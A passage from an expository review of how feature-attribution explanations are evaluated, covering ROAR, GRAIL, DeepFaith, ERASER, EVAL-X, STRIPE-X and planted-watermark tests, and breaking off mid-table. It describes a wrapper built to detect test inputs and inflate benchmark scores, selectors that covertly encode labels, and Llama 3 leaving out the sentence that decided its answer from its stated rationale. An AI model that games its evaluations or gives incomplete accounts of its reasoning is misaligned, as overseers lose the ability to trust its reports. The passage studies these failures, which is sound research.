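Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, offer an explanation for the methods that did worse than random. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores stay until the end, and these may be very informative. Suppose a network has only two classes, "kite" and "parachute", with equal raw scores. A feature then adds 1 to the score for "kite" and 2 to the score for "parachute". The feature raises the kite score, but the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the feature's attribution for "kite" is negative. The feature is therefore still in the image after the high-scoring pixels are removed, and a retrained network can use it to recognise kites.

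The Birdsnap results of Hooker and colleagues fit this account well. Keeping only the top tenth of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients gives an accuracy of 62.64%, and keeping only the bottom tenth, after removing the top 90%, gives 60.30%. A random tenth gives only about 38%. Both ends of the ranking are therefore unusually informative, as expected if the sign of a score is a poor guide to how useful the pixel is for the task. Leaks through the shape of the mask could also contribute. The sign cannot explain everything, because Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single map, which removes the sign, made it only slightly better than random.

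Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. KAFT-C, the version that needs the least computation, keeps the top pixels and retrains only the last layer of the original network. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth as many passes through it, KAFT-C runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also handles the three-pixel example better. If the earlier layers ignore q, the last layer cannot learn to use it, so keeping p gives 100% accuracy and keeping q gives 50%. With full retraining, either pixel would give 100%.

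A mask that reveals the class is still a problem when the top pixels are kept, but it now raises the explanation's score, because high accuracy counts as good. Hooker and colleagues also ran this test, but set it aside because the methods scored too close together. On Birdsnap, it nearly reverses the order of the methods compared with the removal test. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients did best when they kept the top 10% of pixels, with 65.36% accuracy, and almost worst when they removed the top 90%, with 64.54%, where lower is better.

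Cai and colleagues support their tests partly by showing that the tests rank Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, as they say theory would predict. But the axioms behind Integrated Gradients do not guarantee that it finds the pixels whose removal matters most. The tests also favored it by setting removed pixels to the baseline value it uses. On a transformer called SwinT, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues blame the method rather than the test, and suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight path from the baseline to the input. For example, for f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0. That explanation may well be right, but if agreement with theory counts as evidence for the test, the SwinT result should count as evidence against it.

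### Three ways to avoid unfamiliar inputs

One repair, proposed by Hase and colleagues in 2021, is to train the model on damaged inputs from the start. They argued that a model's output for an input unlike its training data depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, which an explanation should not reflect. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, get a similar benefit from how they train their language model, Steerling-8B. Training replaces a random share of the words, from none to all, with a mask symbol, and the model has to restore them. Text with missing words is therefore a normal input "by construction", as they put it.

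This repair is useful to developers who control training, but it does not help explain a finished model. Random masks also differ from the masks an explanation selects, so some masked images may still be unlike those seen in training. The training also changes the model being explained. A model that is often trained on the three-pixel image with p missing will learn to use q instead. Removing p then does no damage, which is correct for the new model but would have been wrong for the original.

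A second repair fills the gap with realistic data. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). It divides a heartbeat into the waves that cardiologists recognise and removes a wave by replacing it with a plausible substitute generated by a statistical model. The classifier then receives something like a heartbeat instead of a flat line.

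The result depends on how good the generator is and what information it has. If a generator restores p from q, it puts back exactly the value the tester removed, and the only pixel the model uses appears irrelevant. Conditional sampling in SHAP has the same disadvantage. GRAIL's generator relies mostly on the region's boundary and the remaining features, so it restores less, but Menadjiev and colleagues report that its uncertainty was poorly calibrated on exactly the datasets where their explanations scored best. Cai and colleagues also object to generated fillings, because most attributions are relative to a baseline and a test that fills the gaps with something else measures a different comparison.

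The third repair is AXE, which Rawal and colleagues proposed in 2025. It measures how well a nearest-neighbour predictor can reproduce the model's outputs from only the features that an explanation ranks highest. AXE uses real cases rather than altered inputs, so unfamiliarity cannot affect the score. But real cases cannot distinguish two features that always agree. In the three-pixel example, q predicts the model's output as well as p does, so an explanation that ranks q highest would get a perfect score. AXE can show which features carry information about the output, but it cannot replace an intervention for finding out which features the model uses.

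### Judging a method by its own removal rule

Many attribution methods compute importance by removing features, and an evaluation then removes features to test the result. A method has an advantage over its competitors if the evaluation uses the same removal rule. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" and try to expose it by scoring every method twice. Each score is a rank correlation between the importance a method gives to parts of the signal and the change in the model's output when those parts are removed. They compute one score by removing parts with GRAIL's generator and the other by using a cruder replacement of the kind that competing methods use.

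| Dataset | GRAIL's rule: GRAIL | GRAIL's rule: best rival | Cruder rule: GRAIL | Cruder rule: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Synthetic, with patient-style data | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| ECG, with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Sensor data (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
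| Sensor data (Wafer) | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL beats every rival on all six datasets under its own rule, but under its rivals' rule it doesn't beat all of them on any dataset. Menadjiev and colleagues say that it still wins on real data under its rivals' rule, but their figures do not support this. On ECGs, it beats some rivals and comes close to others. They deserve credit for reporting both sets of results, since the first alone would have shown GRAIL winning on every dataset.

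A matched test can legitimately check how well a method estimates its own quantity. If a method claims to estimate what happens when a generator replaces a wave, the test should use that generator to replace the wave. A good result does not show that this quantity is a better explanation than a rival's, because the removal rule is itself in dispute. The same caution applies to RISE, which computes its maps by running the model on randomly masked images and did best on a test that also masks images.

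### Training an explainer on the metrics

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, go further and use the tests as a training target. Their explainer is a neural network that takes an input and returns an attribution in one pass. They first generate explanations with existing methods, score them on ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion, and discard any that fall below a threshold on even one. The explainer learns to imitate the survivors. Training then shifts towards a second goal, which is to maximise the correlation between

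Σ sᵢ over the removed features, and the change in the output when they are removed

where sᵢ is the score of feature i, between 0 and 1. The correlation runs over many sets of removed features.

Guo and colleagues evaluated the explainer on the same ten metrics. It had the best average rank, or tied for the best, on each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, which covered images, text and tables. On one network, it took about 3 milliseconds to explain an ImageNet photograph, while Integrated Gradients took 95.

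They argue that scores which maximise this correlation are optimal on all ten metrics and can therefore stand in for ground truth in theory. But such scores do not always exist in the form their proof needs. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness example, removing one symptom changes the output by 3, but removing both changes it by only 2. Scores between 0 and 1 always give the pair at least as large a total as either symptom alone, so no scores can rank these changes correctly. Even where suitable scores exist, they describe how the model responds to one removal rule, and that response is hard to interpret when removal creates unfamiliar inputs.

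In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is direct optimisation of a proxy. Training on the metrics should improve the explanations if the metrics track faithfulness well, but the high scores can no longer serve as independent evidence of faithfulness. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang and Wang, which showed that one can search directly for the sequence of removals that changes the output most, and that the result need not reflect how the model behaves.

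DeepFaith's explainer does not use the model once training is over, so it would do poorly on an existing check that randomises the model's weights to see whether the maps change. The maps would stay exactly the same until the explainer was retrained. Menadjiev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the fast version of GRAIL, which also learns to produce explanations in a single pass. A developer who uses such an explainer has to retrain it whenever the model changes. The developer also needs at least one test that was not used in training, to find out whether the explainer has learned anything about the model beyond how to score well.

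## Two text explanation benchmarks scored highly without better explanations

Guo and colleagues raised faithfulness scores by training an explainer on them. Changing how the model responds to the test can also raise the scores, without changing the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They also got good scores on a second benchmark, EVAL-X, with explanations produced by counting words.

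### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019) collects datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, along with several scores for rationales. A rationale is a subset of the input, such as a few words, offered to explain an output. Human annotators marked rationales in every dataset, and agreement with those rationales measures plausibility. Two other scores, meant to measure faithfulness, need only the model.

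Let x be a text, r the rationale, and f the model's confidence in the label that it predicts for x. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(r) − f(x)

If the rationale contains the words the model relied on, removing them should lower the model's confidence, and keeping only those words should preserve it. In ERASER's original definition, a lower sufficiency score is better. Hsia and colleagues reverse its sign so that higher is better for both scores, and the figures below use their convention.

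Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model labels it positive with a confidence of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 without the rationale, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If someone changes the model to return 0 for the review without the rationale, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest possible value for this review, even though the rationale and the model's prediction for the full review stay the same.

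The two scores compete for the same room. If the model's confidence in the full text is c, comprehensiveness can be at most c and sufficiency at most 1 − c. Adding the definitions shows why the total cannot exceed 1:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = f(r) − f(x without r)

The model's confidence in the full text cancels out. The full text still determines the predicted label and usually the rationale, but the total depends only on the model's responses to two fragments, neither of which resembles its normal input.

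### A wrapper that recognises cut-down text

Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. Its main part is a case detector, a second BERT model that sorts incoming text into 2K + 1 cases, where K is the number of labels. For positive and negative reviews, K is 2, and the five cases are a full review, the rationale for each of the two predictions, and what remains of a review after each kind of rationale is removed. They trained the detector on every training text, along with its rationale and its remainder. The rationale was always the top-scoring 10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words).

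The wrapper then works as follows:

1. If the text looks like a full review, it passes the text to the original classifier and returns the result.
2. If the text looks like a rationale for some label, it returns a confidence of 1 for that label.
3. If the text looks like a remainder, it returns 0 for the label that the full review had, and 1 for another label.

The first distinction is easy to make. If the rationale in the example is "like" and "great", the remainder is "I this movie. The acting is.", and neither reads like a normal review. The detector must also identify which label the model gave the full review, and the remainder usually contains enough evidence for that. On Movies, a dataset of film reviews, the original classifier was still 77.7% confident in its label, on average, without the rationale. The detectors were right in 85% to 94% of cases on Movies and 92% to nearly 100%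 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions.

Slack and colleagues had used a similar wrapper to change the explanations themselves, so that LIME and SHAP would not flag race. Hsia and colleagues changed only the explanation's score. The rationales stay the same as long as LIME and the other methods run on the original classifier inside the wrapper. Running LIME on the wrapper itself could set off the detector, because LIME's perturbed copies of a review also have words missing.

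### What happened to the scores

The table shows comprehensiveness with and without the wrapper. MultiRC is a reading comprehension dataset. The attention rows use the words that the model weights most heavily internally, and the random rows use words chosen at random, without any model.

| Rationale | Movies: plain | Movies: wrapped | BoolQ: plain | BoolQ: wrapped | MultiRC: plain | MultiRC: wrapped |
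|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Sufficiency changed much less, rising by an average of 0.05 on Movies, because the classifier was already confident when given only the rationale. The sum of the two scores, averaged over the four kinds of rationale, rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on Movies and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. The sum reached the maximum of 1 with LIME on BoolQ.

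The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was identical with and without the wrapper on Movies and BoolQ. On MultiRC and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the wrapper lowered the score by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some full texts as fragments.

With the wrapper, even random rationales can score higher than the best unwrapped method. On MultiRC, their comprehensiveness is 0.75 with the wrapper, while the best unwrapped method scores 0.31. On Movies, the wrapper raised their comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for unwrapped LIME, but this result is less reliable. Hsia and colleagues report identical results for random rationales on Movies and BoolQ, for both scores, with and without the wrapper. The Movies row is probably the mistaken one, because its sufficiency of 0.12 for wrapped random rationales requires an average confidence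 in full reviews of at most about 0.88, while the comprehensiveness of 0.89 for attention requires at least about 0.89. The FEVER scores for attention and Integrated Gradients also repeat those for another dataset, but the MultiRC comparison doesn't depend on any of these rows.

This looks like Goodhart's law in the strict sense of Manheim and Garrabrant, because the score partly tracked the goal before anybody optimised it. Random rationales had the lowest comprehensiveness on every dataset without the wrapper, as they should, but beat attention and Integrated Gradients on MultiRC with it. The mechanism is closest to their causal variant, as with the teacher who raises the grades.

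### Rationales that encode the answer

ERASER's scores depend on how the explained model responds to fragments of text. One way to avoid this is to build a model that predicts from a fragment. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. The selected words therefore seem to be a faithful explanation by construction.

This setup is flawed because the selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and pass it on through its choice of words. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, the selector picks a full stop when the review is positive and a comma when it is negative. The predictor then gets every label right from a single punctuation mark. Such a rationale encodes the prediction without showing the reader why the review counts as positive.

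Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone intending it. They trained the published method L2X on the MNIST digits and let its selector show the predictor only one pixel per image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image. One pixel, often plain background, cannot show the shape of a digit, but the selector's choice of pixel can encode which digit it is. Choosing one of an image's 784 pixels can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits of information, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

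The code arises because the selector and the predictor train together, which lets the predictor learn what each choice means. Jethani and colleagues prove that selecting at most one feature is optimal for such a system if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The penalty for long rationales is meant to make them easier to read, but it also pushes the system towards the code.

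A subtler kind of encoding leaves out the feature that decides which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of dying, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could use the troponin result to choose the relevant image and pass only that image to the predictor. The predictions would be good, but the doctor would not learn that the selector had used the troponin result.

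### How EVAL-X detects a code

To catch encoding, Jethani and colleagues proposed replacing the predictor with an evaluator that had no chance to learn the code. They train this evaluator, EVAL-X, on the same data, but hide each feature at random with a probability of one half. Its training objective is to maximise the average of

log q(y | x with random features hidden)

where q is the probability that it gives to the correct label y. With enough data and a good enough network, it learns how likely each label is given the values of any set of visible features. The random masks say nothing about the label, so they teach it no code. Retraining on the selected features, as in ROAR, could teach it the code.

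The evaluator then receives the features that a selector picked. If the evaluator is far less accurate than the selector's own predictor, the selection was probably passing on information that is not in the visible values. For L2X on MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. INVASE, a similar method, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

Jethani and colleagues also proposed REAL-X, a selector trained against this kind of predictor instead of one that can adapt to the selector. On MNIST, its score fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists compared four methods' selections for 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, while the other methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. The radiologists judged whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, so the ranking is better evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible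 than that they are faithful.

### Word counts that pass the test

Hsia and colleagues tested EVAL-X with rationales that use nothing from the classifier except its answer. They first counted how often each word occurs in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new review, they let the classifier predict a label and then highlighted the k words in the review with the highest ratio

frequency under the predicted label / frequency under the other label

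They ran this on Movies with five versions of the evaluator. The classifier's own accuracy was 92.5%.

| Words highlighted | Average accuracy of the evaluator (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

Jethani and colleagues had set no exact limit for a suspicious drop, so Hsia and colleagues chose 10%. By that standard, EVAL-X detects the word-count rationales of one or five words but misses those of ten or more. The misses at 50 and 100 words are clear, but the result at ten words is close to the limit and varied by about five points between versions of the evaluator, so some versions would have detected them.

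The 10% limit would also miss some cases that Jethani and colleagues reported. In one of their artificial datasets, one feature, like troponin, determines which others matter. INVASE selected that feature only 41% of the time, but accuracy under EVAL-X dropped only from 71.3% to 66.8%.

A second trick works even when only one word is highlighted. Someone with a copy of the evaluator can search the review for any word that makes the evaluator output the classifier's label, and highlight that word. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without a copy, training four imitations of the evaluator and using their votes to choose the word. With one highlighted word, the real evaluator reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the classifier.

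It is debatable whether EVAL-X is wrong about the word-count rationales. Unlike commas, words such as "superb" do predict a positive review, and EVAL-X is meant to measure how well the visible values predict the label. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that Jethani and colleagues care more about justifying the label than about explaining a model. But a reader who wants to know what the classifier did is worse off, because the word-count method would highlight the same words for any other classifier that gave the same answer.

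These rationales encode the classifier's prediction, as a small example shows. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. Every positive review contains the word "superb", and a quarter of them also contain "dull". Every negative review contains "dull", and a quarter of them also contain "superb". A classifier that uses the rest of the text gets every review right. The word-count method highlights "superb" when the classifier predicts positive and "dull" when it predicts negative.

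A review that contains "superb" is positive with a probability of 0.8, but a review in which "superb" is highlighted is always positive, because the classifier has already resolved the mixed cases. The choice of word therefore carries more information about the label than the word itself. Given only "superb", EVAL-X assigns a probability of 0.8 to positive. Since that is more than half, it gets every review right, and its accuracy shows no sign of the encoding. The log-probability shows part of it. EVAL-X's average is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22, whereas the full text would allow 0.

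### Later definitions of leakage

The mixed reviews point to a practical danger in highlighting only the words that support an answer, because this makes the answer look more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) studies this problem in methods that explain one class at a time, including LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Its example is an imagined hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The chance of readmission may be 55% given the whole note, but may appear to be 80% if an explanation for "readmission" leaves out the word "denies".

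They prove that if a method explains the true label, its highlighted features can predict that label better, on average, than the full input can. They call this label leakage. Explaining the model's predicted label instead prevents this average gain, but individual explanations can still make the predicted class look too likely. The word-count rationales belong to this second group.

Their remedy is to favour features that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to what they are given the full input. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

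Σ p(y | x) × log(p(y | x) / p(y | visible features)), summed over the labels y

In the hospital example, leaving out "denies" increases this distance from 0 to about 0.16, so a method that minimises it would keep the word, while a method that selects only words in favour of readmission would drop it. Minimising the distance protects readers from overconfidence, but it doesn't directly test whether a selection is a code.

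*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a definition that covers codes. In its example, two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is their sum.

| x₁ | x₂ | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each selection occurs with only one label, so a predictor that has learned the code is always right, even though it never receives both features. A person who does not know the code and sees only that x₁ is 1 cannot tell whether the sum is 1 or 2.

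Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Label leakage occurs if knowing which features the selector chose changes the probability of a label, beyond what the visible values already imply. Feature leakage occurs if that knowledge changes the probability of the hidden features' values in the same way. A selector avoids both if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features in that selection. In the first row of the table, changing the hidden x₂ from 1 to 0 changes which features the selector shows, which is enough to prove that it leaks.

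Their practical method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), satisfies this condition because the selector sees only the features it has already revealed, so its choices cannot leak hidden values. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses the revealed features to decide whether to stop or which feature to reveal next, and it can never hide a feature again.

The guarantee restricts how the method can select words from a text. Nothing is visible when it makes its first choice, so that choice has to follow the same rule for every review, and the method cannot go straight to the word "superb" in the middle of a long one. If it searches for the word, every word it reveals on the way becomes part of the rationale. The guarantee applies to models that make their predictions from the selected features. The top ten words from LIME would generally fail the condition, because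 whether a word makes the top ten depends on the words outside it.

### Measuring the encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in much the same way as label leakage. An explanation encodes if the choice of which features to show gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. A method that always shows the same features never encodes, because its selection doesn't vary between inputs.

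Puli and colleagues reply to Hsia and colleagues that EVAL-X does rule out encoding at its best possible score, if the score measures log-probability instead of accuracy. An explanation reaches that score only if the visible values alone predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of which values to show adds no further information about the label. Puli and colleagues call this weak detection. In practice, however, people want short rationales, which often cannot reach the best score. Strong detection would mean that every explanation that does not encode scores higher than every one that does, and EVAL-X fails this test.

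They prove it with three independent features a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. So c is a switch, like troponin. The scores for several explanations are easy to calculate, and higher is better in both score columns:

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Encoding | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and whichever of a or b it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
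| Only the one that c points to | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The explanation in the second row hides the switch, so it encodes. If the rules allow only one feature, it still gets the best EVAL-X score. STRIPE-X, the measure that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for this:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × encoding

The encoding term is the mutual information between the choice of features and the label, given the visible values, and is 0 if the choice adds no information about the label. The table uses α = 20, as in the original experiments. When the two labels are equally common, an explanation that does not encode can score no lower than log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so a lower score suggests encoding. In the example with "superb" and "dull", the encoding term is about 0.50 and the STRIPE-X score is about −10, so STRIPE-X would detect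 a word-count rationale that EVAL-X scores at 100% accuracy.

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to avoid encoding. They divided each image into four patches, and the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour patch on every image. In Jethani and colleagues' earlier experiments, which had no such limit, REAL-X had always included the feature that determined which other feature set the label. Requiring a very short explanation seems to have brought the encoding back.

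They also found encoding in rationales written by Llama 3, a language model. They gave it artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They told the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that correctly described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective was correct. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. A reader of these rationales would conclude that the second sentence did not matter.

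### How much of the gap remains

In theory, these definitions fix the weakness that Hsia and colleagues found in EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues formalise one of the earlier encoding schemes as "prediction-based encoding". In the picture experiment, it scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, higher than a non-encoding explanation that always showed the same patch. On STRIPE-X it scored −1.30, below the −0.69 limit.

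The practical gap is harder to close because someone has to estimate how much the choice of words reveals about the label. The experiments kept this manageable by using five features, four patches or a sentence from a template. In real film reviews, two ten-word rationales will almost never use the same positions, so there is little data for estimating what each choice reveals. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that when the estimate is wrong, a large α can give a bad score to an explanation that doesn't encode the label, and a small α can give a good score to one that does.

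Even a perfect test for encoding would not test faithfulness. A rationale that always consists of the first ten words of the review encodes nothing, but readers can't learn from it what the model used. EVAL-X and STRIPE-X, like the nearest-neighbour test AXE, measure what the visible values reveal about a label (either the true label or the model's prediction) without intervening on the model.

The ERASER wrapper can't raise EVAL-X scores, because EVAL-X never runs the explained model on cut-down text. ERASER does, so its scores could in principle show what the model depends on, but someone can also manipulate them by changing how the model responds to such text.

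### Whether anyone would submit the wrapper

One objection is that no honest researcher would enter a model with a built-in detector for the test. Anyone who read the code would notice the detector, and a benchmark's rules can ban it, just as a competition's rules can ban training on the test answers.

Hsia and colleagues reply that people should be free to optimise a benchmark within its rules, and that "inspiring such efforts is the very purpose of a benchmark." They contrast ERASER with ImageNet, where lowering the error rate required real advances in computer vision, whereas raising comprehensiveness need not improve explanations. They do not conclude that measuring explanations is hopeless, noting that definitions of privacy also failed several times before researchers settled on differential privacy.

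The reply is convincing for encoding, because encoding can arise without anyone trying to cheat. L2X was meant to give good explanations, but ordinary training produced a one-pixel code. REAL-X had a version of the same problem, even though it was built to avoid it.

The objection is stronger for ERASER. Hsia and colleagues built the detector on purpose, and they do not show a model acquiring the same behaviour without being designed to. This could plausibly happen, though, if a developer added comprehensiveness to a model's training objective. That objective rewards low confidence on texts with missing words, so the model could learn to be less confident on any broken text. Even without such training, small accidental differences between models may matter. On BoolQ, the unwrapped scores of the three real methods all lie between 0.03 and 0.09, so if a model happened to lose an extra 0.06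 of confidence on broken text, its score would rise by as much as the gap between the worst and best methods.

Requiring everyone to explain the same unmodified model would rule out the wrapper. LIME's lead over attention on Movies, 0.38 against 0.18, would then not come from a manipulated model, although the problem of unfamiliar inputs would remain. The restriction protects comparisons between explanation methods, but not comparisons between different models that come with their own rationales, which ERASER also invites.

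Researchers still use the two ideas behind ERASER's scores, and some now describe the results more narrowly. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) scores the features that language models cite as reasons for their recommendations and risk scores. It tests whether changing those features alters the output (necessity) and whether keeping them preserves it (sufficiency). The paper says its scores record how the output observably depends on the features under particular changes to the input, and it does not claim to recover the model's internal computations. Stronger changes produced higher necessity scores, so a score means little unless the reader knows which change produced it.

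## Tests with a planted correct answer

The scores from ERASER and EVAL-X are hard to interpret because nobody knows which words the classifier used. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a feature in the training data, confirming that the model depends on it, and checking whether an attribution method finds it. The method's success on this test is then a proxy for its success on models that rely on unknown features.

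### Forcing a model to use a watermark

A model may ignore a planted feature, so planting one does not guarantee a known correct answer. If a hospital stamps a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, a model could reach high accuracy from the watermark, the tumours or both, so a map that highlights only the tumour might be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. Its designers expected a correct map to highlight only the background, but a model trained on those pictures also did well when shown only the animals.

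Zhou and colleagues alter the data in two steps:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. The original content of the images then supports an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the labels are coin flips.
2. Change part of each image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image that is now positive.

A model that clearly beats max(r, 1 − r) on new images must be using the change, because luck is not a realistic explanation. If 200 test images are labeled by coin flip, for example, the chance of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

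The score for an attribution method is the share of the attribution that falls in the changed region:

Attr% = Σ|sᵢ| over the region / Σ|sᵢ| over the whole image

The region counted as correct has to include every place where a change could have occurred. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. A map that highlights the top edge of a negative image is then correct, even though there is no watermark there.

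### Saliency maps on relabelled birds

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on randomly labeled images of pairs of similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. Each network's data had one of five changes: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Since that accuracy had to come from the changed region, Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all of the attribution to fall there.

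No method consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the region when the region covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. Results also depended on the kind of change, and the methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent. LIME, for example, can cover up a watermark and measure the effect, but its perturbations are unlikely to create one.

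Attribution to the change should also rise during training, as the network gets better at using it, but only SHAP with the watermark showed a steady rise. When Zhou and colleagues made the changes harder to see, no method was reliable on the faint ones, which people most need help finding.

They then raise r so that the original labels carry some information. For a perfectly accurate network, they calculate that the changed region's Shapley share of the accuracy is at least 1.5 − r, or at least 70% when r is 0.8. Many maps fell outside that range. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the Shapley share divides up average accuracy, while a map divides up a single output.

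Even in the first experiment, 100% may not be the correct answer. High accuracy shows that the watermark determines the predicted label, but other features can still affect the size of the output. Suppose a network outputs 5w + b, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b depends on the background and lies between −4 and 4. A positive output means a positive label. The output always has the same sign as w, so the network is always right. But if b is 4 on a watermarked image, the background contributes 4 of the output of 9, and a faithful map gives the watermark only 56% of the attribution. Nothing in training on random labels favors such a large b, and Zhou and colleagues argue that any distraction by other features is small. Still, a score of 69% doesn't prove that the remaining 31% is wrongly attributed.

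The share can also understate how useful a map is. If a watermark covers 5% of the pixels and each watermark pixel scores ten times as high as each pixel outside it, Attr% is only about 34%. A person looking at that map would see the watermark immediately.

### Attention and rationales on beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention mechanism learned this pattern and reached over 97% accuracy. Attention assigns each word a weight, and the network classifies the weighted average of its internal representations of the words. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than they would get by chance.

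In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all the same word, chosen at random. In 11 training runs with the informative articles in the second half, the informative articles received 12.0% of the attention on average and the uninformative ones received 12.6%. The results varied widely from run to run, though every network was over 97% accurate.

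A likely reason is that the network processes the whole review before it computes the attention weights, so the representation of "beer" can already encode whether the word before it was "a" or "the". The weights correctly describe how the network averages its representations, but they don't show which words the information in those representations came from.

Rationale models, which select some words and classify the review from those alone, did much better. On the simpler reviews, almost all of them selected nearly the best possible set of words. On the harder reviews, they still selected almost nothing but articles, but they sometimes included uninformative articles and left out informative ones, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly conclude that the extra articles had influenced the label. Zhou and colleagues did not find models using a code, such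 as selecting a comma to mean "negative".

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Zhou and colleagues knew where to look for the planted feature, but a hospital engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know where to look for a spurious one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

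To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the planted class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did. Then they compared the maps from both kinds of model with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut, using SSIM. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

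| Method | Tag, spurious model | Tag, normal model | Blur, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
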